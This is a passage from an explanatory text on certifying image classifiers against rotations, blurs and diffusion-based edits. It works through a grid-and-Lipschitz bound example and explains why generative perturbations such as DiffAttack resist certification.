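The accuracies above are all upper limits, whereas a certificate proves that no allowed change alters the network's label for a given image. Such a proof is much easier when the change has few parameters. Sehwag and colleagues note that rotations and blurs have so few that an attacker can search their whole range.

Testing many angles does not prove anything about the angles in between. For a proof, the developer also needs to know how fast the network's scores can change. Let m(γ) be the correct label's lead over the next best label when the picture is rotated by γ degrees. If the lead can change by at most K per degree, and the developer tests angles γ_i at intervals of h degrees, then every angle lies within h/2 of a tested one and

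$$m(\gamma) \ge m(\gamma_i) - \frac{Kh}{2}$$

Suppose the range runs from −30 to 30 degrees, h is 0.1 and K is 20. The developer has to test 601 angles. If the lead is above 20 × 0.05 = 1 at all of them, no angle in the range can change the label. It is difficult to prove a K small enough to be useful. Mohapatra and colleagues avoid a new proof for each kind of change by adding layers in front of the network that carry out the rotation or recolouring. Existing tools for certifying norm balls can then work on the few parameters of the change instead of the pixels.

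The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters. At the same resolution, two parameters need 361,201 tests and five need about 78 trillion. A grid becomes impractical even as an attack, because ten values for each of five changes give 100,000 combinations. Hsiung and colleagues used about 250 gradient steps per image and found more adversarial images than their grid search did.

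A generative model has far more parameters. For a picture 224 pixels square, Stable Diffusion's latent holds 3,136 numbers, so no grid could cover it. A norm ball for a photograph has even more parameters, but methods such as PixelDP can still certify small pixel changes, helped by the ball's simple shape. With a generator, the allowed pictures are whatever the model produces from nearby latents, and nobody has a simple description of that set. A proof would have to track the possible values through every denoising step and the decoder before reaching the classifier. The bounds would usually widen at each layer until they allowed almost any picture.

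A certificate also depends on the correct label staying the same throughout the range. That assumption is reasonable for a rotation of 10 degrees but not for an edit that can replace the object. DiffAttack has no fixed limit, so there is no defined set of pictures for a proof to cover.
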